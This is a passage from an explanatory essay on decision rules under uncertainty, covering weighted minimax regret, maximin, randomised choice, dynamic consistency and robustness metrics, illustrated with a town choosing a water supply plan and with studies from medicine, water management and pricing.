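|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8.6 | 44 |
| B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 29 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| D | 12.6 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Weighted minimax regret switches from plan B to plan C, because C's main drawback was its large regret if the river holds up, and the town now doubts that it will. The switch occurs when the membership of scenario 3 drops below about 0.34.

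Weighted maximin switches from plan A to plan B because multiplying the payoffs in scenario 3 by 0.1 makes them so small that they look like the worst results for A, B and C. This gives the scenario more influence, although the town wanted to reduce it.

### Why regret passes and maximin can fail

Weighted minimax regret has all three properties because the best option in a scenario has no regret there. Its weighted regret stays zero however large the scenario's membership is, so raising the membership can only count against options that are not the best in that scenario. If a scenario has zero membership, every option's weighted regret there is zero, so the scenario can't affect any option's largest weighted regret.

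Weighted maximin fails on both counts when payoffs are positive. If the town considers scenario 3 impossible and gives it zero membership, every plan has a lowest weighted payoff of 0, so the rule ranks them all equally. It can also fail to respect degree of membership. Suppose the moderate drought has a membership of 0.4 and the other scenarios have 1. Weighted maximin then chooses plan C, which is the best plan in a moderate drought. If the town takes moderate droughts more seriously and raises their membership to 1, the rule switches to plan A, which handles them less well.

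The trouble comes from where zero falls on the payoff scale. If the town records each payoff as a loss from 126, the highest score in its table, every number is negative or zero. Reducing a scenario's membership then makes that scenario look less bad, and plan A remains the maximin choice when scenario 3 has a membership of 0.1.

Apart from ties, weighted maximin respects degree of membership when all payoffs are negative. Raising a scenario's membership lowers the weighted payoff of that scenario's best option least, so the change cannot put it behind an option it was ahead of. Dominitz and Manski say the property can fail even in this case, but their example is wrong because it treats a higher membership as raising a negative payoff, when it lowers it.

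Measuring losses only partly fixes the rule, because its choice can still depend on the starting point. If a severe drought has a membership of 0.9 and the other scenarios have 1, plans A and C tie when the town measures losses from 126, but plan B wins when it measures them from 1,000. Regrets are the same whatever the starting point, so using them avoids this problem.

### What does a membership of 0.1 mean?

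Under weighted minimax regret, a scenario's membership determines how much its regret counts. A regret of 100 points in a scenario with a membership of 0.1 counts as much as a regret of 10 points in one with full membership. Plan C's score of 8.6 therefore guarantees that the plan falls at most 8.6 points short of the best plan in scenarios 1 and 2, and at most 86 points short in scenario 3.

Dominitz and Manski also apply the idea to a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. Suppose monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if they are ill, while treatment is worth 0.7 in both cases because of its side effects. Treatment is better if the chance of illness is above 30 per cent. If the doctor knows only that the chance is between 10 and 60 per cent, the largest regret is 0.3 for monitoring and 0.2 for treatment, so min-max regret favours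 treatment. If the doctor gives chances above 40 per cent a membership of only 0.3, the largest weighted regret of monitoring falls to 0.1 and the doctor chooses monitoring instead.

Without degrees of membership, the choice depends only on the two ends of the doctor's range. Statisticians usually allow for any chance of illness from 0 to 100 per cent when they calculate confidence intervals. A doctor who used that whole range as the list of scenarios would treat this patient whatever the evidence. Dominitz and Manski suspect that doctors rarely consider every value equally possible.

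A Bayesian may object that these numbers are just probabilities under another name. Dominitz and Manski reply that probabilities describe how likely each scenario is once the list is settled, while membership describes doubt about the list itself. They also want a method for people who cannot form probabilities they trust. But someone who can't say whether a scenario has a 10 or a 40 per cent chance may not be able to give it a membership of 0.1 with confidence either. Dominitz and Manski plan to ask real decision makers for such numbers, and see their usefulness in practice as the main open question. The town would not need a precise number, since it only has to decide whether scenario 3's membership is above or below about a third.

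Some of the mathematics appeared earlier in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, where Halpern and Leung (2013) attach weights between 0 and 1 to probability distributions instead of scenarios, and choose the option whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. In their example, a delivery robot falls down some stairs, and its program allows for either one or ten broken cupcakes. They ask why the program should exclude every other number, and object that an ordinary set of distributions still draws a "sharp boundary" around what is possible.

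Halpern and Leung's rule is the same as weighted minimax regret when each distribution puts all its probability on one scenario. It becomes ordinary minimax regret when every possible distribution has weight 1, and expected value when only one distribution has positive weight. Dominitz and Manski's more distinctive contribution is to ask what to do about scenarios missing from the list.

### Scenarios nobody has described

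The philosopher John Stuart Mill, whom Manski quotes, thought that the known facts probably fit many hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive". Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics. In 2005, Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the US central bank as if it had been averaging three theories of the economy since 1960. Economists had not yet developed two of those theories in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of the two a starting probability of 1 per cent. Dominitz and Manski argue that in 1960 both belonged in a *residual state*, a catch-all for whatever the list leaves out.

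Nobody can fill in the payoffs for a scenario that hasn't been described. If those payoffs could take any value, any option might fall short by any amount, and neither weighted regret nor weighted expected welfare could rank the options. Some economists assign probabilities to the unknown payoffs. Dominitz and Manski instead ask the chooser to set bounds on how much better or worse one option could be than another.

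Suppose the town is choosing only between plan A, the recycling plant, and plan D, the large reservoir. Over the three listed scenarios, minimax regret selects D, because its largest regret is 40, compared with 86 for A. But the engineers worry about unknown problems with a large dam. They judge that A would be between 60 and 200 points better than D in the residual scenario.

If m is the membership of the residual scenario, plan D's weighted regret there could be as high as 200m. This exceeds plan A's 86 once m is above 0.43, and the town switches to the recycling plant. If m is lower, the possibility of a surprise does not change the choice.

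Weighted expected welfare does not always determine which plan is better. Over the listed scenarios, plan D's payoffs total 42 points more than plan A's. The residual scenario reduces this lead by between 60m and 200m points. Plan D is therefore better if m is below 0.21, and plan A is better if m is above 0.7. Between those values the ranking depends on payoffs that nobody knows, so the town would need another rule.

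Dominitz and Manski use this method to interpret the *precautionary principle*, which favours safe options over ones that could bring nasty surprises. They take their example from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who describe a regulator choosing between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are bad, an analysis of the known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. Under weighted minimax regret, the regulator should choose the well-understood option if its largest weighted regret in the listed scenarios is smaller than the other option's largest weighted regret in the residual scenario.

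Climate policy is one possible application. If warming could exceed the forecasts of every existing model, rapid emissions cuts may be the safe option, and gradual cuts may leave us exposed to surprises. Dominitz and Manski say that the minimax regret studies using six climate models would then be too optimistic.

This makes the precautionary principle precise, but the result depends mostly on the bounds. The town's engineers assumed that surprises would hurt the reservoir more than the recycling plant. If they had worried about an unknown contaminant in recycled water, the bounds would have favoured the reservoir. Someone who feared unexpected economic harm from rapid emissions cuts could use the same method to argue for gradual ones. People who disagree about which option is safe will have to settle that first. Dominitz and Manski also admit that choosers may struggle to assign the residual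 scenario a degree of membership.

### Who should draw up the list?

Anyone who controls the list can steer the result. Under minimax regret, an official who wants the large reservoir could leave out the moderate drought. A supporter of plan C could leave out the full river or add the collapse in crop prices.

A person could make any plan win by inventing the right scenario. Under minimax regret, they need one where their favourite beats every other plan by more than the favourite's own largest regret. For plan A, that might be a chemical spill that ruins the river and the farm water, leaving A with 100 points and the others with 10. Under maximin, they need a scenario where the favourite scores at least its worst score so far and every other plan scores less than that. The only limit on these tactics is what the other participants find plausible.

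Manski calls the practice of choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". Adding an implausible scenario is easier to catch than omitting a plausible one, because opponents can see the added scenario in the table and challenge it but have to think of the missing one themselves.

A list can also be too short without any bad intent. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found weaknesses in Britain's preparations for a pandemic, including too much reliance on one scenario, pandemic influenza, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations. The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess a wider range. The UK government says it has since brought "greater external challenge" into its national risk assessment.

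In Britain, the National Energy System Operator draws up the scenarios for electricity planning and recommends how much capacity to buy. A panel of four outside experts checks the analysis, and a minister makes the decision. In *Security of Electricity Supply*, a July 2026 letter to the operator, Shanks (2026) confirms having reviewed both the panel's advice and the operator's report.

The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) points out that the operator would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but pays nothing if the country buys too much capacity. The panel therefore assumes that the operator will tend to be slightly too cautious, though it has found no evidence of substantial abuse.

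The operator now represents more of the uncertainty with probability distributions and uses fewer scenarios in its regret calculation. To keep its recommendation as cautious as in earlier years, it added 0.4 gigawatts to the regret result for the winter of 2027–28, bringing the total to 5.0 gigawatts. It had added the same amount the year before. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) expected a shorter list of scenarios to leave less room for discretion, but it describes the extra capacity as ad hoc, so some of the discretion has moved from the list to the adjustment. The panel supports the addition for now and wants clearer criteria for it.

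The town could borrow some of these safeguards. It could agree on the scenarios before the engineers calculate any payoffs, so that nobody knows which plan an extra scenario would help. It could also invite each plan's critics to propose the scenario they fear most, and require the same standard of evidence for removing a scenario as for adding one. If the two sides still disagree about including a scenario, the engineers can report the membership at which that scenario would change the choice.

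## Randomised choice and new information

The town has so far had to pick one plan outright, but it could also choose by lottery. Under a worst-case rule, a lottery can be better than any single option. Suppose one option pays 0 and 10 in two scenarios, and another pays 10 and 0. Each pays 0 in its worst case, but tossing a fair coin between them gives an expected payoff of 5 in both scenarios. The lottery helps because the two options do badly in different scenarios. It creates the kind of halfway option that Milnor's convexity condition favours.

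Someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to randomise. A lottery's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its options, so it cannot be higher than the best of them.

A lottery does not raise the maximin value in the town's table either. Plan A's payoff of 40 in a severe drought is higher than any other plan's, so any lottery that might select another plan has an expected payoff below 40 in that scenario.

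### A lottery between two reservoirs of risk

Randomising helps a good deal under minimax regret. The best lottery leaves out plan B, the compromise, and mixes plans C and D. If plan C has probability x, the expected regret is 40 − 32x in scenario 1, 48(1 − x) in scenario 2 and 86x in scenario 3. The last two are equal when x is 24/67, or about 36 per cent.

| Choice | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest expected regret |
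|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 20 | 29 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan C | 8 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Plan D | 40 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Plan C with chance 24/67, plan D with chance 43/67 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |

No other lottery does better. If scenario 1 has probability 0, scenario 2 has probability q and scenario 3 has probability 1 − q, the expected regret is 86(1 − q) for plan C and 48q for plan D. These are equal when q is 43/67. The expected regret is then 30.8 for plans C and D, 33.7 for B and 59.0 for A, so no lottery among the plans has an expected regret below 30.8. A lottery's largest expected regret in any scenario is at least as high as its average under any probabilities, so 30.8 is the lowest expected regret the town can guarantee.

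These probabilities are the *least favourable prior*, the one that makes the chooser's lowest achievable expected regret as high as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that, in any finite table, this regret equals the smallest maximum expected regret a lottery can achieve. The best lottery under minimax regret is therefore also a best choice for someone who believes the least favourable prior. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the same holds for maximin, with its own least favourable prior. Under the town's prior for minimax regret, plans C and D both have an expected payoff of 68.2, ahead of B at 65.4 and A at 40.

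### Does the town believe its prior?

Bayesians conclude that anyone who uses minimax regret acts as if they held the least favourable prior, and should ask whether they believe it. For the town, this prior gives a severe drought no chance, which its engineers would reject. Bayesians also see no point in the lottery, because even under that prior building C or D outright is exactly as good, and a chooser who follows Savage's axioms never needs to randomise.

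The usual reply is that the prior is a by-product of the calculation. Lim and Park stress that it depends on the decision rule and on the available options. If the farmers refuse to sell water, plan C is no longer available, and the best lottery picks plan B with probability 20/31 and plan D with probability 11/31. The probability of a severe drought under the least favourable prior then rises from 0 to 21/31, or 68 per cent. The farmers' refusal is not evidence about the river, so neither figure can be the town's own estimate of the chance of a severe drought.

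A Bayesian can respond that, whatever the town believes, it is behaving oddly if it acts as though droughts become more likely when farmers change their minds. The defender's better argument is that the lottery keeps expected regret to at most 30.8 under every possible set of probabilities, while no single plan can guarantee less than 42.

### One draw

The town will run its lottery only once. If the river holds up, the town has a 36 per cent chance of having built plan C and falling 86 points short, more than twice the largest shortfall possible under plan B.

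Whether expected value is the right measure depends on what the scores mean. If the town set them so that a sure 50 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, they already include its dislike of gambles, and there is no reason to count it again. If they measure only how good each result would be once it happened, the town could reasonably object to such a wide spread between the possible results.

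*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) discusses a similar problem with medical treatments, where a rule with low average regret can still leave a high chance of a serious loss. One remedy is to square the regrets before averaging, so that a shortfall of 80 points counts four times as much as one of 40. A town that did this would have about a 71 per cent chance of choosing plan B and a 29 per cent chance of choosing plan D. It would never choose plan C, which could fall short by 86 points.

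The town would also have to accept the result of the draw. If the lottery selects plan C, a council that applies minimax regret again will want plan B or another draw. The guarantee of 30.8 is useful only if the council can commit to the result beforehand.

The guarantee also assumes that the scenario does not depend on the result of the draw. This is reasonable for a river, whose flow is unaffected by a lottery, but not for a saboteur who can see where the guards have gone. If the scenario could depend on the draw, the worst case would be a full river if the draw selected plan C and a moderate drought if it selected plan D. The lottery's expected regret would then be 61.6, and the town should build plan B without a lottery.

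### Lotteries over routes and networks

Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2018), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, study lotteries in problems where the chooser must pick a set of items, such as the roads that make up a route. The shortest route is easy to find when the travel times are known, but finding the single route with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The same is true of most problems of this type.

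In this model, an adversary knows the chances in the lottery but not the result of the draw, and randomising makes the regret problem efficiently solvable whenever the ordinary problem is. If the adversary also saw the result, the original hard problem would return. Expected regret depends only on the chance that the chosen route includes each road, so the planner does not need to consider a separate chance for each of what may be billions of routes across a city. Linear programming can find the best set of road chances, and a lottery over at most one more route than there are roads can produce them. The adversary's side of the calculation gives the least favourable prior.

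Mastin and colleagues also prove a limit on what randomising can achieve. With k scenarios, a lottery cannot reduce the smallest maximum regret below 1/k of its original value. For the town, that limit would be 14, but the lowest value it can reach is 30.8. The full reduction occurs when someone must pick one of k items, and each scenario makes a different item cost 1 and the others nothing. Any single item then has a maximum regret of 1, while a lottery that gives each item an equal chance has a maximum expected regret of 1/k.

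Their proof gives a reason to use equal weights, since it shows that the option with the best equal-weight average never has a largest regret more than k times the minimum. Plan D, the town's choice by that rule, has a largest regret of 48, compared with a minimum of 42.

The method works for a finite list of scenarios, and also when each item's cost can vary within its own range. For more general sets of possible costs, even calculating the largest regret of a single route can be NP-hard.

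### Giving people different treatments

A health service can get the benefit of a lottery without leaving the overall result to chance, because it can give different patients different treatments. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that will infect everyone and kills anyone who does not get the right treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. An individual patient cannot hedge, but if the community gives each treatment to half its people, half are certain to survive.

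Suppose more generally that the average result of treatment A lies between L_A and U_A, and that of treatment B between L_B and U_B, with no further information. If a fraction z of patients get B, the largest possible loss from giving B to too few is (1 − z)(U_B − L_A), and the largest loss from giving it to too many is z(U_A − L_B). Minimax regret makes the two equal:

z = (U_B − L_A) / [ (U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B) ]

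For example, suppose the survival rate is between 40 and 70 per cent with A and between 30 and 90 per cent with B. The formula then assigns 50/90 of the patients, or about 56 per cent, to B. The largest regret is 22 percentage points, compared with 50 if everyone gets A and 40 if everyone gets B.

Maximin would give everyone treatment A. Both treatments can be at their worst together, with survival rates of 40 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, and each patient moved from A to B then lowers the average. When one scenario is the worst for both treatments, splitting the population cannot raise the worst-case survival rate, just as a lottery cannot help the town in a severe drought. In the x-pox case the two treatments cannot both fail, so maximin would also split the population in half.

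Many people object to splitting because they think patients in the same condition should get the same treatment. Manski replies that splitting treats these patients equally beforehand, because each has the same chance of getting either treatment, but he accepts that it does not treat them equally afterwards. Societies already tolerate this kind of inequality in random tax audits, jury service and clinical trials. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calculates how a ban on splitting would change the largest regret. If the two possible losses, U_B − L_A and U_A − L_B, are scaled to add up to 1, the largest regret is z(1 − z) with splitting and the smaller of z and 1 − z without it. When z is one half, the ban doubles the largest regret from 0.25 to 0.5.

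Splitting a population is also different from tossing one coin for everybody, although the two have the same expected regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) considers data that are pure noise. A planner minimising expected regret may use that noise to decide for the whole population, as if tossing a coin, or may treat exactly half. Under squared regret, treating exactly half is better because it has the same average regret with no added variation.

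Concern about who bears the losses can justify splitting even when the effects are certain. In *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), the planner dislikes large differences in regret between groups. Suppose a treatment helps half of the patients by 3 points and harms the other half by 1, and doctors cannot tell which patients are in which half. Treating everyone gives the best average outcome. A planner who minimises average squared regret would treat only 90 per cent, so that the harmed half bears slightly less of the loss.

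### Learning as the results come in

Splitting has a further advantage if the planner will face the same choice again, because the first group's results show which treatment is better. In Manski's example, a school district considers adding a summer programme before high school. Students currently complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. At first, the average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4. Each year the district observes how many students in the first group completed another grade, and recalculates the share of new students to enrol.

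| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new students enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

Each year's students get the allocation that minimax regret recommends given the evidence so far, so the district does not ask anyone to accept a worse choice for the sake of later students. The method needs groups whose results do not affect one another. Manski notes that governments could apply different emissions rules to different firms, but all the emissions would still enter one atmosphere.

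### When a good plan looks wrong later

The district is not being inconsistent when it changes its allocation, because it has learned something. Under worst-case rules, however, a chooser can plan a response to every possible piece of news and then want to abandon that plan when the news arrives.

In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player who treats every mixture as possible and ranks bets by their lowest expected payoff chooses bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow, over bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow. The lowest expected payoff is $67 for bet IV and $33 for bet III.

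Someone then draws a ball and truthfully announces that it is not yellow. Bet IV can now win only on black, and there may be no black balls, so its lowest expected payoff is $0. Bet III can now win only on red, and at least a third of the remaining balls are red, so its lowest expected payoff is still $33. The player is therefore willing to pay a dollar to switch to III. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the player does no better than by choosing III at the start, and ends up a dollar worse off whenever the ball is not yellow.

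The reversal happens because the unknown numbers of black and yellow balls offset each other before the announcement but not after it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the best plan in advance and the best action afterwards generally differ when people use a set of probabilities in this way. They then have to decide which to follow. A Bayesian with a single probability distribution does not face this choice, because the original plan remains optimal after updating, a property called *dynamic consistency*.

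### A treatment that cures 99 per cent

Lim and Park extend the problem to minimax regret in medical trials. They use an example from Stoye in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 recover on the new one, yet minimax regret selects the old treatment.

For each treatment, doctors subtract the failures from the recoveries, and they choose the treatment with the larger result. When the groups are the same size, this is the treatment with the higher recovery rate. The rule is exactly optimal in advance when a fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment and nothing is known about the recovery rates. Here the old treatment scores 550 − 450 = 100 and the new one 99 − 1 = 98, so doctors would choose the old treatment despite its lower recovery rate. A fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, so a bad decision in this case hardly affects the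 rule's average performance.

Lim and Park use the least favourable prior to judge such cases. They prove that a minimax choice remains optimal for someone who starts with that prior and updates it on the data. Doctors can then ask whether the updated prior is believable. Here, every least favourable prior assumes that the recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The danger of regret is greatest at that difference, because a trial would usually detect a larger one and a smaller one would matter less. No data can change this assumption, yet the trial found a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. Almost nobody would want to act on a belief that the true difference is 2.3 points.

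The two researchers found less extreme cases in an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men underestimated how many others supported women working outside the home. The experimenters corrected this belief for half of them and offered to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who had received the information signed their wives up, against 1 of the 16 who had not. A conventional one-sided test at the 5 per cent level favours giving the information, but minimax regret favours withholding it, because few men signed up in either group and the larger, informed group therefore had more men who did not.

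Lim and Park list 18 subgroups with this kind of disagreement, two at the 5 per cent level and 16 more at the 10 per cent level. They searched many overlapping subgroups, so the list shows that the problem occurs in real data but not how common it is.

Minimax regret can also lead a decision-maker to ignore relevant evidence. Suppose a government has two equally precise studies of a policy, each from a different foreign country. The policy's effect at home could differ from its effect in the first country by up to 2 standard errors, and from its effect in the second by up to 1. The first study finds a benefit of 5 standard errors, and the second finds a harm of 0.05. With these bounds, a government following minimax regret uses only the second study and rejects the policy. Yet the first study indicates a benefit of about 1 standard error even after subtracting 2 for differences between countries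 and 1.96 for chance.

### Planning for the later choice

Lim and Park propose two criteria that avoid these reversals, one based on payoffs and one on regret. The chooser first decides how to act after each possible set of data, z. For that, they need a set Q(z) of probability distributions that they would then take seriously, such as those that fit a confidence interval. They also need a probability μ(z) for seeing each set of data. The regret version chooses the plan δ that achieves

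min over δ of Σ μ(z) × [ max over p in Q(z) of the expected regret of δ(z) under p ]

The plan is consistent because it minimises the largest expected regret separately for each possible result. If every plan is available, the probabilities μ(z) affect how good the whole plan looks in advance, but not what the chooser does once the data arrive. In the medical trial, a confidence interval centred on the measured difference leads doctors to choose the treatment with the higher recovery rate, 99 per cent.

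Lim and Park also give axioms for both criteria. The central axiom applies the sure-thing principle only to the data, so what the chooser would do after one trial result must not depend on what they would have done after another. The chooser can still be cautious about the state of the world.

The urn example shows a drawback of consistency. Suppose the player expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, and guesses that the chance is one third. The payoff version of the criterion values bet III at $56 and bet IV at $33, so the player chooses III from the start and never switches, but gives up bet IV's known two-thirds chance of winning to avoid a later change of mind. Someone who can commit to a plan, such as a regulator with a binding approval rule, may reasonably prefer the original guarantee.

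### Weighting regret by likelihood

Halpern and Leung designed their minimax regret rule with weighted probability distributions partly to handle new information. They were unhappy with the standard method, which updates each distribution in a set separately and keeps them all. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. After 100 tosses, the standard method still treats the whole range as equally possible, even if 70 were heads.

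Halpern and Leung multiply each distribution's weight by the probability it gave to the observed data, then rescale the weights so that the largest is 1. In the town's case, each scenario can stand for one distribution. Suppose the last ten years were wet, and a run of ten wet years has a probability of 10 per cent in scenario 1, 20 per cent in scenario 2 and 50 per cent in scenario 3. If all the weights start at 1, they become 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Plan B's largest weighted regret stays at 42, while plan D's falls from 48 to 19.2, so the town switches to the large reservoir.

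As more data arrive, the weight on the distribution closest to the truth tends to 1 and the other weights tend to 0, so the rule starts as minimax regret and gradually turns into expected value. This works only if the source of the data is stable, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. If the river could move from one scenario to another, the wet years might be a poor guide to the next fifty, and weighting by likelihood would make the town too confident.

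### Options that have lapsed

Min-max regret can also lead someone to reverse a choice without learning anything new, because options drop off the menu as time passes. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use the example of a student with an exam in two days. The payoffs here fit their conditions.

| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day 1 |
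|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 26 | 20 |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Play both days | 20 | 5 | 21 |

Under minimax regret, the student plans on the first day to play and then study. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student compares only the two remaining plans, the largest regret is 10 for studying and 5 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student keeps the lost plan in the calculation, the largest regrets are still 16 for studying and 21 for playing, so the student studies as planned.

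Halpern and Leung prove that this remedy always works when the chooser learns nothing new. It would also help the town, because if plan C lapses after the council has chosen plan B, the council will keep to B if it still counts C but switch to D if it doesn't. A student who thinks lost opportunities should not count can plan ahead instead. Foreseeing that playing on the first day would lead to playing on the second, the student would rule out "play, then study" at the start and compare the other two plans, which leads to studying on both days.

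When the chooser does learn something, keeping the lost options is still necessary, but the beliefs must also meet a condition called *rectangularity*. For an ordinary set of probabilities, this roughly requires that any chance the set allows for a piece of news can be combined with any beliefs the set allows after that news. Ellsberg's urn fails this test. The set allows for there being no yellow balls, and also for all the non-yellow balls being red. Combining the two gives an urn of 90 red balls, although the player knows that there are only 30. Halpern and Leung extend the condition to weighted sets, and acknowledge that beliefs often don't satisfy it in practice.

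## How the rules behave in large applied problems

The town can work out each rule's choice by hand because it has only four plans and three scenarios. In practice, planners may face thousands of scenarios and more options than anyone could list. They need to know how often the rules disagree, how much they could lose by using the wrong one, and how hard it is to compute each rule's choice.

### How often the rules disagree

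We can compare two rules by counting the pairs of options that both rank in the same order. The town's four plans form six pairs. Maximin and the equal-weight average disagree on all six. Maximin and minimax regret agree only that B is better than D, while minimax regret and the average agree on four pairs.

In 2018, McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, applied this test to three water problems that earlier studies had modelled:

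- Adelaide, in Australia, needs more water. The options are 72 combinations of desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes, and the payoff is the share of years in which supply meets demand. There are 125 scenarios.
- Lake Como, in Italy, has to store water for farms without flooding the city of Como. The options are 19 policies for releasing water, with 28 climate scenarios and separate scores for flooding and irrigation.
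- The Waas is an imaginary Dutch river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta. The options are 11 long-term flood plans, with 3,000 scenarios and separate scores for damage and deaths.

The study compared ten measures of robustness, including maximin, minimax regret, the equal-weight average, Hurwicz's rule and *maximax*, which ranks options only by their best payoff. Another, called undesirable deviations, adds up how far an option's worse results fall below its own median. Two more describe how an option's results are distributed, such as how sharply they peak. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which two measures agreed.

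| Measures | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and average | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and average | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |
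| Average and peakedness | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

Outside Adelaide, maximin, minimax regret and the average agreed on at least 89 per cent of pairs, far more than on the town's table. In Adelaide's worst scenario, many plans fail to meet demand in every year, so their lowest payoff is zero and maximin ranks them equally. The study counts two rules as agreeing on a pair only if they give the same order or both report a tie, so a pair that maximin ties and the average separates counts as a disagreement. Adelaide's low figures therefore come more from maximin's ties than from rules ranking plans in opposite orders. Leximin could break many of these ties.

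McPhail and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each measure into three choices: whether to use payoffs, regrets or a pass mark; which scenarios to count; and how to combine the results. Two measures tend to agree if these choices are similar, or if one of the two options being compared beats the other in most scenarios. The method of combining results mattered most. Peakedness disagreed with almost every other measure because it describes the pattern of an option's results, not how good they are.

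The 6 per cent for irrigation at Lake Como has a similar cause. Warming will reduce the snow that fills the lake for summer, and the harm varies widely between scenarios and policies. The undesirable deviations metric compares each policy only with its own median, so a policy that is always poor can score better than one that is usually good but sometimes does badly.

Two rules can agree on nearly every pair of plans and still choose different ones. The 11 Waas plans form 55 pairs, so 98 per cent agreement means that two rules differ on one pair, which could be the top two plans. The study's design probably raised the level of agreement. Earlier researchers had chosen the Lake Como policies to balance flooding against irrigation, but this test scored each aim separately. A policy that favours flood protection will usually limit flooding better than one that favours irrigation, whatever the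 climate, so any sensible rule will rank it higher on that aim.

According to McPhail and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Lempert and Collins (2007) found that three approaches led to similar results, but one by Herman and colleagues (2015) found that the measure used could significantly change which option was chosen.

### The cost of using the wrong rule

Even a rare disagreement between the rules can be expensive. In *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) calculated the possible cost for a seller who must set a price without knowing how much buyers are willing to pay. The scenarios are the possible distributions of buyers' valuations, and the payoff is the expected revenue per buyer. The seller may choose the price at random. They compare maximin, minimax regret and minimax relative regret, which maximises the guaranteed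 share of the best possible revenue.

If the seller knows only that every buyer values the product at $10 to $100, the three rules lead to very different prices. The last row of the table is a compromise between them.

| Rule | Price | Lowest revenue | Largest regret | Lowest share of best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Always $10 | $10 | $90 | 10% |
| Minimax regret | Random, from $37 to $100 | $0 | $37 | 0% |
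| Minimax relative regret | $10 with a 30% chance, otherwise random up to $100 | $3 | $70 | 30% |
| Compromise | $10 with a 58% chance, otherwise random from $33 to $100 | $5.80 | $63 | 18% |

Under maximin, the seller charges $10 because every buyer will pay that much, but forgoes $90 a sale if they would all have paid $100. Under minimax regret, the seller picks the price at random from a distribution that keeps the expected regret at $37 for any valuation above $37. With this distribution, the seller sells nothing if all the buyers value the product at $30.

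To put the three aims on one scale, Anunrojwong and colleagues express each result as a percentage of the best any pricing method could achieve on that aim. The maximin price scores 100 per cent for lowest revenue. It scores 41 per cent for regret, because its maximum regret is $90 and the smallest achievable is $37, and 33 per cent for the guaranteed share. The compromise scores about 58 per cent on all three.

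The calculation was repeated for sellers who know the highest possible valuation and one or two other facts about buyers. The next table gives each method's score on the aim on which it does worst, in the least favourable case tested.

| What else the seller knows | Maximin | Minimax regret | Minimax relative regret | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation | 58% | 44% | 68% | 92% |
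| Mean and variance | 51% | 49% | 71% | 86% |
| Median valuation | 34% | 0% | 41% | 61% |
| Lowest valuation | 33% | 0% | 31% | 58% |

To find the compromise, a computer tries a percentage, such as 80%, and checks whether any random price reaches it on all three aims. It raises or lowers the percentage until it finds the highest one that works. Each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

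When the seller learns the variance as well as the mean, the compromise's score falls from 92 to 86 per cent, although extra information cannot hurt the seller. The score falls because the information also improves each specialised rule that the compromise is measured against.

Minimax regret looks worst in this table because it often avoids low prices altogether, but the table shows the least favourable cases. If the seller knows that the median valuation is high, the lowest score for the minimax regret price is better than the lowest scores for the other two rules. The compromise also does much better in some cases, scoring 98 per cent when the median is 60 per cent of the highest valuation.

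The study suggests that decision-makers "need not compromise among criteria". That is fair when the seller knows the mean, because the combined method gives up at most 8 per cent on any criterion. It is too optimistic for a seller who knows only the $10 minimum and must give up $4.20 of a guaranteed $10 to do reasonably well on regret. A seller who needs that guarantee to stay in business should charge $10.

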